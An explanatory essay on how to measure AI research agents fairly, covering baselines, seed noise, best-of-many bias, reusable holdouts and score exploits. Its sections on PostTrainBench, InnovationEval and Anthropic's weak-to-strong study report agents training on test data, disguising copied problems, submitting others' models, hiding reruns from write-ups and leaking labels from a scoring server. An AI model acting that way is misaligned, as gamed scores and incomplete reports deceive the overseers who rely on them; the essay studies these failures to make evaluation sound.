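Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* shows how much a modest change in the baseline can matter. It describes 153 runs in which agents based on 18 models tried to speed up the training of a small GPT model, a task known as the nanoGPT speedrun. The score was the number of training steps needed to reach a set loss, and the human record was 2,600. The baseline was an already tuned recipe that the public leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 steps. The recipe needed 3,290 steps to pass Prime Intellect's own check against lucky results, and the agents started from that figure.

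| Best result | Steps | Share closed from 3,290 | Share closed from 3,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 7.2% | 1.5% |

The strong result hardly changes, while the weak one loses four-fifths of its value. The reason is easier to see from the part of the gap that remains open. Fable 5 finished 126 steps short of the record and Kimi K2.7 finished 640 steps short, and neither number depends on the baseline. Changing the gap from 690 steps to 650 raises Fable 5's open share from 18.3% to 19.4%, and Kimi K2.7's from 92.8% to 98.5%. In general:

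new share = 1 − (1 − old share) × (old gap / new gap)

A small claimed gain therefore needs a much more careful baseline than a large one.

Moving the ceiling multiplies every share by the same factor, so the highest shares change by the most percentage points. The 2,600-step record was still an unmerged leaderboard submission. If it failed and the record were 2,700 steps, Fable 5's share would rise to about 96% and Kimi K2.7's only to 8.5%. The baseline and the record should also pass the same check. If the record recipe, like the baseline, needed 40 more steps under Prime Intellect's rule, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap.

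Percentage improvements have the same weakness when models start from different baselines. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, agents tried to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. They were meant to start from the record of 1.98 seconds, but two of the three models could not improve on it, so the evaluators let those two start from an older solution that took 2.59 seconds. A model that cut 23% from the older time would still take 1.99 seconds, which is no faster than the record.

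### What makes a baseline fair

An automated loop tunes whatever it is given, so its gain over an untuned baseline includes improvements that routine tuning would have produced. Suppose that an ordinary search over learning rates and batch sizes would have cut the laboratory's 60-minute run to 55 minutes. Measured from that tuned baseline, the agent's 51-minute run closes 27% of the gap to 40 minutes, rather than the 45% measured from the original 60. A fair comparison gives the old recipe as many tuning runs as the new one received.

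A weak starting program is still useful for measuring engineering skill. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks, each with a correct but deliberately suboptimal starting program and an expert's solution as the reference. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.739 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when LLM judges reviewed each model's best solution to each task, only 3 of 252 counted as new approaches. An average of 0.739 on this scale therefore shows that agents can apply known techniques well, which is valuable but different from discovering new ones.

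The human side of the comparison needs an effort limit too. A leaderboard record is the best of many people's attempts, and a published method is one that worked well enough to publish. Many researchers would have found nothing in the time an agent takes to close 20% of the distance to either, so the 20% figure understates how the agent compares with a typical researcher. Comparing an agent's best result with that of a person who had only a day overstates the agent's performance. The amount of human effort also matters when interpreting Anthropic's April 2026 study, in which agents far outdid the human baseline.

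Comparing runs at equal time and at equal compute can give different winners. On the nanoGPT task, Fable 5's best run closed 82% of the gap over 8.7 days, while the best run from Claude Opus 5, the runner-up, closed 54% over 2.9 days. After the first 24 hours, they had closed 41% and 36%. Prime Intellect found that these two models led however it measured the budget, but most of the difference between their final scores appeared after the first day.

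In the results of Li and colleagues, one Opus 4.7 run cost about $90 per task at list prices, compared with $16.50 for GPT-5.5. Three GPT-5.5 runs would therefore cost about $50, and the best of three averaged 0.772, which is higher than the average for a single Opus 4.7 run. Someone who can check results cheaply might sensibly prefer GPT-5.5, even though its average for a single run is lower.

The methods that the research loop produces should also be compared with the baseline at equal compute. If a new training method takes twice as long to run, the old method should be given twice as long too. Otherwise, the apparent improvement may be one that the old method could match with the extra compute.

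Finally, a comparison may be unfair if the model has read the paper that sets the ceiling, because a high score may then reflect recall rather than research ability. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Prime Intellect's agents worked offline, and their winning ideas were all similar to ones already in the literature. Possible recall isn't a problem if the laboratory only wants a faster recipe, but it matters a great deal if the claim is that agents can make discoveries.

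### How research benchmarks set their scales

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, was an early evaluation of agents against human experts on open-ended machine learning research, using purpose-written tasks that ran for 8 to 32 hours. METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, rates a model by how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that the model can complete about half the time. Unlike a fixed record, this scale has no ceiling, but it still depends on what counts as completing a task. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

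*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) set its ceiling at 51.1%, the average score of the developers' own finished versions of the base models that agents were given to improve. A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. Agents had 10 hours on one high-end processor to improve a base model on a particular benchmark, with web access but no starter code. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice.

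The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% when they received most questions without examples, so the agent closed 36% of the gap. But the same base models scored 18.1% with a few worked examples in the prompt and no training. Measured from that baseline, the agent closed only 15% of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 9.9%, which is about 6% of the gap measured from the first baseline and −25% measured from the second.

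The two baselines suit different purposes. Rank and colleagues fixed the prompts so that any gain would come from training. But much of that gain may come from teaching the model to format its answers correctly, and they expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily that way. For a laboratory deciding whether to use the trained model, 18.1% is the better baseline because the laboratory can get that score without the training.

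The results behind the average are also very uneven. Rank and colleagues weight each benchmark by the inverse of its gap, so the 36% is the plain average of the shares of the gap closed on the seven benchmarks. Opus 4.6 closed 89% of the gap on function calling (writing correctly formed commands for other software) but only 9% on creative writing. On a multiple-choice science test it closed 61% with a score of 25.5%, about what random guessing would achieve. The base models had scored 8.5%, far below chance, probably because they often failed to give a usable answer. When the baseline is below chance, the agent gets credit for gains that guessing alone would produce.

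Agents sometimes scored above the ceiling. One based on GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent had trained the model for that one test, while Google had used far more compute to build a general assistant. The 89% is also only as reliable as the LLM judge that checked for cheating. In the 10-hour runs, this agent trained on the function-calling test's own data for three of the four base models, apparently because the file was labeled "train".

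That judge read the agents' code, and any run it flagged received the untrained base model's score. Among the agents added later in the study, it raised 23 flags against five. The methods varied:

- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times, with a comment in its code saying that the aim was to overfit.
- Opus 4.6 copied coding problems into supposedly synthetic training data and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot.
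- Kimi K2.5 studied the health benchmark's grading files and wrote training data to match. In another run, after its training attempts failed, it submitted the developer's finished model as its own.

Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags. Giving flagged runs the base score removes the reward for cheating, but the average then measures both skill and rule-following, so a low score may come from a failed idea or from a good agent that broke the rules.

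The best score had risen from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months, and the models in that study are now well behind the frontier. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI has since had one of its models carry out this stage of training on another. In a loosely worded prompt, a researcher told GPT-5.6 Sol to find the right settings, choose processors, launch the training and check that it was running. This is work on a real product, but the result can't be expressed as a share of a gap, because it includes no measurement of what OpenAI's staff would have achieved with the same model.

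In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) rebuilt the starting point of five papers from major 2025 conferences. They kept each paper's data, scoring code and older methods, but removed the method the paper introduced. The agent had to beat the strongest older method. To limit contamination, they chose papers newer than the models' training data, restricted web searches to pages from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses related to the papers.

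An agent based on GPT-5 beat the older method in 1 of 15 runs. The benchmark's headline scale makes this look better than it was, because it divides the agent's score by the paper's score. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 86.8% for the older method and 88.0% for the paper's new method. Dividing by the paper's result gives 0.91, which sounds close to success. The share of the gap between the two methods that the agent closed is −5, because the agent finished 6.3 points below the older method and the gap is only 1.3 points.

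The gap formula also works poorly on these tasks. In the one successful run, on explaining predictions from time series, the agent scored 0.589 on the first of two measures, compared with 0.448 for the older method and 0.463 for the paper's method. The agent therefore closed 940% of the gap, but the percentage is this high only because the gap was 0.015, about the same as the reported variation in the baseline (0.013). The agent scored below the older method on the second measure. The raw scores and the number of runs that beat the baseline are more informative here than either ratio.

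Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested whether agents lacked ideas or the ability to carry them out. They gave the agent a short description of the missing method's main idea, without code or settings. Even then, its results mostly stayed below those of the older methods. Another 12 hours and $10 of model use did not help either. The agents were based on models from 2025, so these failure rates probably overstate the difficulty for current ones, but the reasons for reporting the baseline beside every score apply to newer models too.

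### InnovationEval

The most demanding recent comparison with a published method is InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which tests whether an agent can match a human discovery it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The baseline was a strong existing method, and SDPO's improvement over it set the ceiling.

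Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and cut off their internet access. Each agent had to come up with a new technique, implement it, run experiments, interpret the results and keep going until it succeeded or gave up.

Only Sol made a real improvement. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When the evaluators compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains outside the task, the figure dropped to 15%.

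An invented example shows how equal timing can have this effect. Suppose that after ten hours the baseline method reaches 60% and the human method reaches 70%. A slower method reaches 63.5% after twenty hours, which looks like 35% of the human gain. If it had reached only 61.5% after ten hours, then it achieved 15% of the gain in the same time as the others. Even Sol's 15% seems to have come from existing methods it had access to, so Owen and Bye do not count it as a useful innovation.

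Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although its write-up reported one. When progress stalled, both agents reran nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances at a lucky score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's write-up left them out. Both agents also described their mechanisms at length as though these were new and effective, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either way, a person had to check every claim, which uses up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

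The models released next probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never named the technique when describing its work, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO", so Owen and Bye attribute most of the score to memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the original result, which suggests that agents still struggled to implement an idea even when they had it.

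The 15% figure comes from one paper and a handful of runs, and the human result is a published success, so the figure does not estimate how much of a researcher's job agents can do. The human method is also a fair ceiling only until the next generation of models trains on it, which happened here before Epoch AI had finished writing up the results.

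## Telling a real gain from noise and luck

A better score may come from a better method or from a luckier run. Telling these apart requires repeating the measurements, adjusting for the number of attempts, and doing a final check on data the search never used.

### Variation between seeds

Suppose the laboratory's five runs of its old recipe took 57, 59, 60, 61 and 63 minutes. The mean is 60 minutes and the standard deviation, the typical distance of a single run from the mean, is 2.2 minutes. If the times follow a bell curve, about one run in eleven will finish in 57 minutes or less with no change to the recipe. The agent's first 57-minute run was therefore weak evidence that its higher learning rate had shortened training.

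An average of several runs varies less than a single run. Its typical error, the standard error of the mean, is the standard deviation s divided by the square root of the number of runs n. For the five runs it is 2.2/√5, or about 1 minute, and halving it would take twenty runs. When the laboratory compares two recipes with n runs each, the standard error of the difference is s × √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each recipe needs roughly

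n = 16 × (s/d)²

A 3-minute improvement takes about nine runs of each recipe to detect, and a 1-minute improvement about 80.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this noise for coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models with two agent programs and two settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Each of the twelve combinations attempted the same 500 software problems ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. A combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied with the randomness setting at zero, because the hardware and software that run a model do not repeat calculations exactly.

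Small differences between runs grow as an agent works. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (pieces of words) and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, yet most papers report only one run. The three models tested are open and well behind the frontier, so a current agent's noise may differ, but anyone can measure it the same way.

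A score can vary even when the model stays fixed. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports a small model that scored between 42.9% and 47.5% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition depending only on the evaluation seed, even though each score was an average over eight attempts per problem. Retraining adds more variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. The differences between them were larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. But all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and at similar length, so a laboratory has to measure noise separately for each quantity it cares about.

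### The best of many attempts

Even a careful estimate of the noise in one score is misleading if the lab reports the best of many scores. If 150 equally good methods each get one noisy score, the top scorer will look about 2.65 standard deviations better than it is. For example, if an agent made 150 worthless edits to the 60-minute recipe and ran each once, the fastest run would take about 54 minutes.

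Hill-climbing has the same bias, because each new edit must beat the luckiest run so far. The agent in the example tried twenty ideas and reached 51 minutes. Twenty worthless ideas would have produced a best time of about 56 minutes, so luck may explain part of the result but probably not all of it. An agent can also get extra chances at a lucky result by rerunning nearly the same recipe, as both agents did in InnovationEval.

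Averaging reduces the bias but does not remove it. With eight runs per edit, the best of 150 worthless edits would still look about 2 minutes faster than the baseline. Rerunning the winner on fresh seeds removes the bias if the laboratory reports only the new runs, because the luck that helped the winner's first score does not carry over to them.

### The nanoGPT runs

In Prime Intellect's 153 runs on the nanoGPT speedrun, agents had to bring a small model's validation loss below 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent ran a script that trained the recipe eight times on fixed seeds. A checking program that the agent could not change accepted the record only if the mean loss was below 3.27859. Prime Intellect estimates the chance of passing by luck alone at roughly one in a thousand.

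We can estimate the noise between runs from that figure. A recipe whose true mean loss is exactly 3.28 passes only if its eight-run mean falls at least 0.00141 below that value. On a bell curve, one value in a thousand lies more than 3.09 standard errors below the mean, so the standard error must be 0.00141/3.09, or about 0.00046. Multiplying by √8 gives a standard deviation of about 0.0013 for a single run. This is realistic, since *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), an account of a record attempt on a related speedrun, reports noise of about 0.0014.

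A one-in-a-thousand risk adds up over many attempts. After 100 independent tries with recipes that only just miss the target, the chance of at least one false record is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. After 1,000 tries it is 63%. Keeping the total risk across 100 tries at one in a thousand would require limiting each try's risk to one in 100,000. A modest change would achieve this. The agent could either require an eight-run mean below about 3.2781 or keep the old limit and run each recipe about 15 times.

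False records under this rule would also come from recipes that narrowly miss the target. A recipe with a true mean of 3.281 would pass only if its measured mean fell more than five standard errors below that. The drawback is that the rule often rejects small real gains. A recipe with a true mean of exactly 3.27859 passes only half the time.

The number of runs has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, an agent can keep adding runs until the average dips below the limit, and each run gives it another chance to pass. In earlier experiments, some models abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. Prime Intellect also required a statistical margin in an earlier speedrun experiment to prevent "seed hacking", or picking seeds that happen to do well. Fixing the seeds prevents this too, but leaves a smaller risk that an agent testing many recipes on the same eight seeds will end up with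 one that suits those seeds. Only fresh seeds would reveal this.

#### How the stronger agents handled noise

The stronger agents tried an idea on one seed, tested borderline results on three, and ran all eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. Suppose a change lowers the loss by 0.001, which is less than the noise in one run. Compared with a well-measured baseline, it will look harmful in about 22% of tests on one seed, 9% on three and under 2% on eight. Weaker agents abandoned whole families of ideas after one seed and discarded small gains that could not set a record alone. They also treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad.

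One run is enough to judge an idea when the effect is much larger than the noise. djdumpling dropped about a third of ideas after a single run. One of them made training 15% faster but left the loss 0.04 too high, almost 30 times the noise.

The stronger agents also retested old results. After adding a change to the recipe, they removed the other components one at a time to see which still helped. Kimi K3 deleted two components behind an earlier record because a new one had made them useless. Claude Opus 5 retested a setting under a new recipe and set a record with it, and one of Fable 5's late retests saved 31 steps. Retesting is good practice because a negative result applies only to the recipe it was tested on. But every retest is another chance to get lucky, so it should count as an attempt.

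Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs clustered near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a recipe on the same seed changes the loss slightly, though much less than changing the seed does. Several agents therefore began comparing recipes on a shared seed.

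The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the two recipes' results across seeds. If single runs have a standard deviation s, the difference between two runs on a shared seed has a standard deviation of

s × √(2(1 − ρ))

If the correlation between two recipes' scores on the same seed is ρ = 0.9, one pair of runs on a shared seed is as informative as ten pairs on different seeds, while at ρ = 0 sharing a seed doesn't help. A small change to the learning rate may leave most of the seed's effect in place, but a change to the model's shape may not, because the same seed then produces different starting weights. An agent should therefore measure ρ for a few pairs of recipes before relying on shared seeds.

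#### Noise in the ranking of models

The comparison between models is also noisy. Two runs of the same model with the same agent program finished about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising. If results follow a bell curve and 54 steps is a typical difference between runs, the standard deviation is about 48 steps, and the best of three runs will look about 40 steps better than an average one. Opus 5's final lead of 10 steps over Kimi K3 is therefore little evidence that it is the better model. Fable 5's lead of 194 steps over Opus 5 is much harder to attribute to luck, although Fable 5's run also lasted three times as long.

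### How repeated use turns a test set into training data

Running more seeds does not help if the search has adapted to the test data. A test set measures a candidate fairly only if it was not used to choose that candidate. The agent learns a little about the test answers from every score and uses this to choose its next candidate. After enough rounds, it has in effect trained partly on the test set.

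Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack that involves no learning. An attacker submits many sets of random answers to a test with hidden yes-or-no labels. Half the submissions score slightly above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those and submits their majority vote, which combines their luck into a larger gain. With 4,000 labels and 400 random submissions, the vote scores about 57% on the test but still only 50% on new data. Using the scores to build a new submission therefore inflates the result about three times as much as reporting the best of the 400, which would add only about 2 points.

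#### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, a method for safely reusing a held-out test set. The agent can see the training data, while a separate program keeps the test data and compares each submitted model's accuracy on the two sets. If the accuracies differ by less than a threshold, such as 1 percentage point, the program returns the training accuracy, which the agent already knows, so the agent learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, the program returns the test accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program stops answering once the budget runs out.

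The program also adds noise to the threshold so that no single test example can noticeably change the answers, which keeps the agent from working out individual labels. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the agent can safely ask can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as few of those questions reveal overfitting.

The proven bound is too conservative to use as it stands. The theorem's formula requires nearly six million test examples to answer 150 questions within 5 points at 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Neural networks would also use up the budget quickly, because they often score far better on their training data than on other data. The theorem allows the first estimate to come from another source, so a laboratory could compare the hidden set with an open validation set instead of the training data.

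#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler way to limit what leaks. It shows a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set step. With a step of 1 point and a best score of 75%, a submission that scores 75.6% leaves the leaderboard at 75%, while one that scores 76.3% moves it to 76%. The attacker who submits random answers learns almost nothing, because most submissions get the same score back.

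The guarantee holds because an agent that receives few distinct replies can follow only a limited number of paths, and so can reach only a limited number of candidates. If the test set is large enough to measure all of those accurately, the score is reliable whichever one the agent reaches. With k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's worst-case error is proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n. On an ordinary scoreboard, the attack above produces an error proportional to the square root of k/n, which grows far faster with k.

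Choosing the step is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically, based on how much the new submission and the previous best differ across individual test examples. When they used this version to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, the ranking barely changed. There had been little overfitting in that contest, so this shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors. The evidence that the Ladder stops overfitting comes from the simulated attack.

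Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a stricter version of the Ladder on AI research agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. After each submission, the agent learned only whether it had beaten the previous best. Across eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, agents with this one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores. A laboratory may lose very little by hiding exact scores from its agents.

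The one-bit version also has a simple error limit for scores between 0 and 1:

largest error = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

N is the number of possible feedback histories, n is the number of test examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With 50 submissions, about 14 million histories could lead to a seventh improvement. Because the limit depends on N only through its logarithm, with 5,000 examples the limit at that point is still below 4.7 points, compared with 2.4 for the first submission. A tighter calculation for the classification tasks gave limits of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and held-out scores were 0 to 1.9 points.

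### What an automated agent can break

These guarantees assume that the agent learns about the test data only through the official replies. An agent with access to the test files may read them. It may also have seen the test data in its own training, or download a model trained on it. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace and banned pretrained models where they might have contained test data. When they gave agents the examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, 38 of 102 successive best models scored more than 10% better on validation than on held-out data.

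Agents differ in how readily they do this. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* compared two in the same loop. One kept to general solutions even when they scored worse, while the other memorised the rows that determined its score. A loop that reports only that score will favour the second agent.

Parallel agents also violate Blum and Hardt's assumption that each competitor has one account, which they make because every account with its own Ladder leaks information separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten agents that pool their findings would therefore need about ten times as much test data as one agent, unless they all share one Ladder.

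The guarantees also cover only new data of the same kind as the test data, and they apply to a particular trained model. If an agent trains one recipe with fifty seeds, the Ladder can confirm that the best of the fifty models is slightly better than the others, but not that the recipe will do as well when it is trained again.

To check for overfitting, Bertran and colleagues had a model summarise the winning method in a short prompt, then gave the prompt to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set, the old code or the log. In ordinary runs, prompts of 32 tokens were enough to match 38 of 41 results to within 5%. In the runs that encouraged cheating, the fresh agent failed to reproduce any of the 38 overfitted results, even with 128 tokens, but failed on only 6 of the other 64. The check works because a real method can usually be described in a sentence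 or two, which is too short to hold thousands of memorised answers. It would wrongly reject a good method that needs a long description, so a failure is a reason to look more closely rather than proof of overfitting.

### How much of the gain survives

In loops that hide the test data, agents have so far overfitted less than the theory allows. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) re-examined the medals that agents lose on MLE-bench by picking the wrong final solution, which earlier work had largely blamed on overfitting. The team split the data once, hid the labels and had a separate program score every candidate. They used one hidden set to guide the search and another to choose the final solution.

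After 24 hours, agents using this system averaged the 71.8th percentile among human competitors, while agents that scored themselves averaged 56.8. After 72 hours the averages were 76.0 and 56.3, so only the agents with consistent scoring had kept improving. Choosing the final solution with the search set worked almost as well as choosing it with the unseen set, so the agents had not badly overfitted the search set. Most of the earlier loss seems to have come from agents repeatedly changing how they measured themselves and from bugs that produced perfect scores. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) similarly suggests that the loss grows with the number of different validation methods among the candidates, not with the number of submissions, but it does not test this.

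Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, from September 2026, compares validation scores with hidden test scores. Agents work on 29 research tasks for 24 hours each and can submit as often as they like. They see a validation score after every submission but never the hidden test score. The relative gap is (V − T) divided by the larger of |V| and |T|, where V is the validation result and T is the hidden test result, both averaged over the whole run. A V of 0.60 and a T of 0.54 would give a gap of 10%.

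On average, the hidden scores kept rising through the 24 hours, so much of what the agents learned carried over. But in one of Fable 5.1's runs, the hidden score sometimes fell when the validation score reached a new high. Bespoke Labs warns that a gap between the two scores does not prove overfitting, since the hidden test may be harder. A gap that widens during the run would be stronger evidence. Models that submitted more often did not score higher on the hidden tests. The correlation was −0.26, which could be chance with so few models.

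The same benchmark includes a test much like the short prompts of Bertran and colleagues. Bespoke Labs condensed the lessons of earlier runs into one sentence and gave it to an agent at the start of a short run. The hint raised Opus 5's hidden score from 0.441 to 0.547. A full day of search raised it to 0.592, so the hint produced about 70% of that gain.

Results are worse where researchers have reused a small public test for a long time. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reran published methods for improving small models' mathematical reasoning under the same conditions. Many of the original claims relied on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. The reported gains for one method, OpenRS, were 10–15%. In the rerun, its three versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% over ten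 seeds, compared with 28.7% for the base model. The base model's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds.

Other gains were repeatable but did not transfer to new problems. A method called LIMR raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%, far more than seed noise can explain. On the 2025 problems, however, the resulting model scored 7.8%, slightly below the original model's 8.7%. Running more seeds on the 2024 problems would not have revealed this. Scores also depended on hardware, and one model's score varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

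Hochlehnert and colleagues may judge some methods too harshly. They count STILL-3 as no significant improvement, although its 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors if seeds are the only source of error. That gain shrank to 1.7 points on AIME 2025, but DeepScaleR gained about 8 points in both years, and the gains from training on worked solutions from larger models generally held up. These were small models from early 2025, so we can't infer much from the results about which training methods work best today, but the checks that exposed the weak claims are still useful.

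### A protocol for confirming a gain

Before the search starts, the laboratory should run the baseline on enough seeds to estimate the noise, and set aside test data that neither the agent nor the search program can access. It should also write down the rule for success, including the number of runs. The agent can then screen ideas on one seed, preferably one also used for the baseline, drop the clear failures, and repeat borderline cases on two more seeds. These screening scores are used only to choose finalists.

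Each finalist then runs on fresh seeds, alongside new runs of the baseline on the same hardware. Suppose the 51-minute recipe averages 53 minutes over five fresh runs and the old recipe again averages 60. The gain is 7 minutes with a standard error of about 1.4, so it is real, but it closes 35% of the gap to the 40-minute ceiling rather than the 45% measured during the search. If the laboratory confirms several finalists, it should divide the risk of a false pass it accepts by the number of finalists.

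The laboratory tests the winning recipe once on the unseen data and must not show the agent the result. If the recipe fails and the search resumes with knowledge of that result, the test has become part of the search, and the laboratory needs new unseen data for the next test.

The report should then list every attempt, including crashes, reruns, abandoned ideas and changes to the scoring. Readers need the number of attempts because a result that passes a test with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being passed by luck is much stronger evidence if it passed on the first try than on the hundredth. The program that runs the experiments should keep this log, since InnovationEval showed that agents may not report their own reruns.

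## How agents raise a score without doing the task, and how it is found

Repeated runs and unseen data can show that a gain is repeatable, but not that it came from doing the task, because a flaw in the scoring is often repeatable too. In one study from 2026, agents almost completely solved a research problem but also found exploits that the authors had not foreseen. In another, an audit cut an agent's measured improvement from 22.0% to 7.6%.

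### Nine agents on the weak-to-strong problem

In an April 2026 study, Anthropic gave AI agents the problem that PGR was designed to measure, which is how to train a strong model well using only a weak model's labels. In the technical account, Wen and colleagues describe a set-up small enough for each training run to take less than two hours. Both models came from the open Qwen family. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the strong model had 4 billion. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. In two other tasks, they had to judge whether a given solution to a mathematics or programming problem was correct.

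To set the human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23. The team then started nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to begin. The agents shared findings on a forum and could copy each other's code. Their workspaces held no correct labels, so an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. After five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, the best method had reached 0.97.

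Many of the agents' methods were sensible. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how reliable the weak teacher was on different kinds of example, then used the strong model's tendencies to correct labels that were probably wrong. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, trained the strong model only on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the patterns it had already learned. Without the starting suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR of almost three times the human baseline, instead of more than four times.

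The human baseline is modest. Two researchers worked for seven days, or about 110 hours in total if they kept office hours, compared with 800 agent-hours. The researchers were also tuning published methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The comparison shows that agents can cheaply beat a week of competent tuning, but we don't know what the researchers would have found with the same freedom and as many hours.

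### The exploits nobody predicted

The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In the mathematics task, the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. An agent could therefore ignore the teacher and approve whichever answer appeared most often.
- The solutions in the coding task came from several language models, some of which wrote correct code more often than others. An agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and judged each one by its group.
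- Agents also wrote tests for the code and ran them, which gave the answers without using either the teacher or the strong model.
- The server's scores were precise enough to reveal individual answers, because a small change in the predictions produced a visible change in the PGR. Agents used this to learn the labels of the five test examples they were least sure about.
- In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation of models.

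None of the authors had predicted these exploits, even though they had worked hard to remove patterns from the data. For example, they had balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't guess the label from how hard the problem was. When they patched the environment, the agents found new exploits. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries.

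Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same exploits appeared. The best-of-N table helps explain this, since going from 1,000 submissions to 100 removes less than a quarter of the gain from luck. Agents also need only a few submissions to learn five labels, and hardly any to exploit shortcuts in the data, because they can find those by studying the data.

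### What a PGR of 0.97 is worth

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the chat test set was essentially a validation set, because the agents could query it without limit. The chat task had no hidden test like the one Bespoke Labs kept, so the 0.97 is a score from the search and was not confirmed on hidden data.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97. With a 20-point gap, a typical random error of one point in accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05, so the luckiest of 1,000 equally good submissions would look about 0.16 better than it is, compared with the actual rise of 0.74. But this calculation doesn't set an upper limit on the error, because a search that builds each submission on earlier scores can inflate the result much more, as Blum and Hardt's attack showed.

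Testing the methods on other data gives better evidence. The team applied two methods that the agents had found on the chat task to mathematics and coding, retuning only the settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, double the human baseline for coding. A lucky seed or a leaked label from the chat data can't help with mathematics problems, so much of this method's gain is probably real. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code. Retuning on the new data may have raised all these figures a little.

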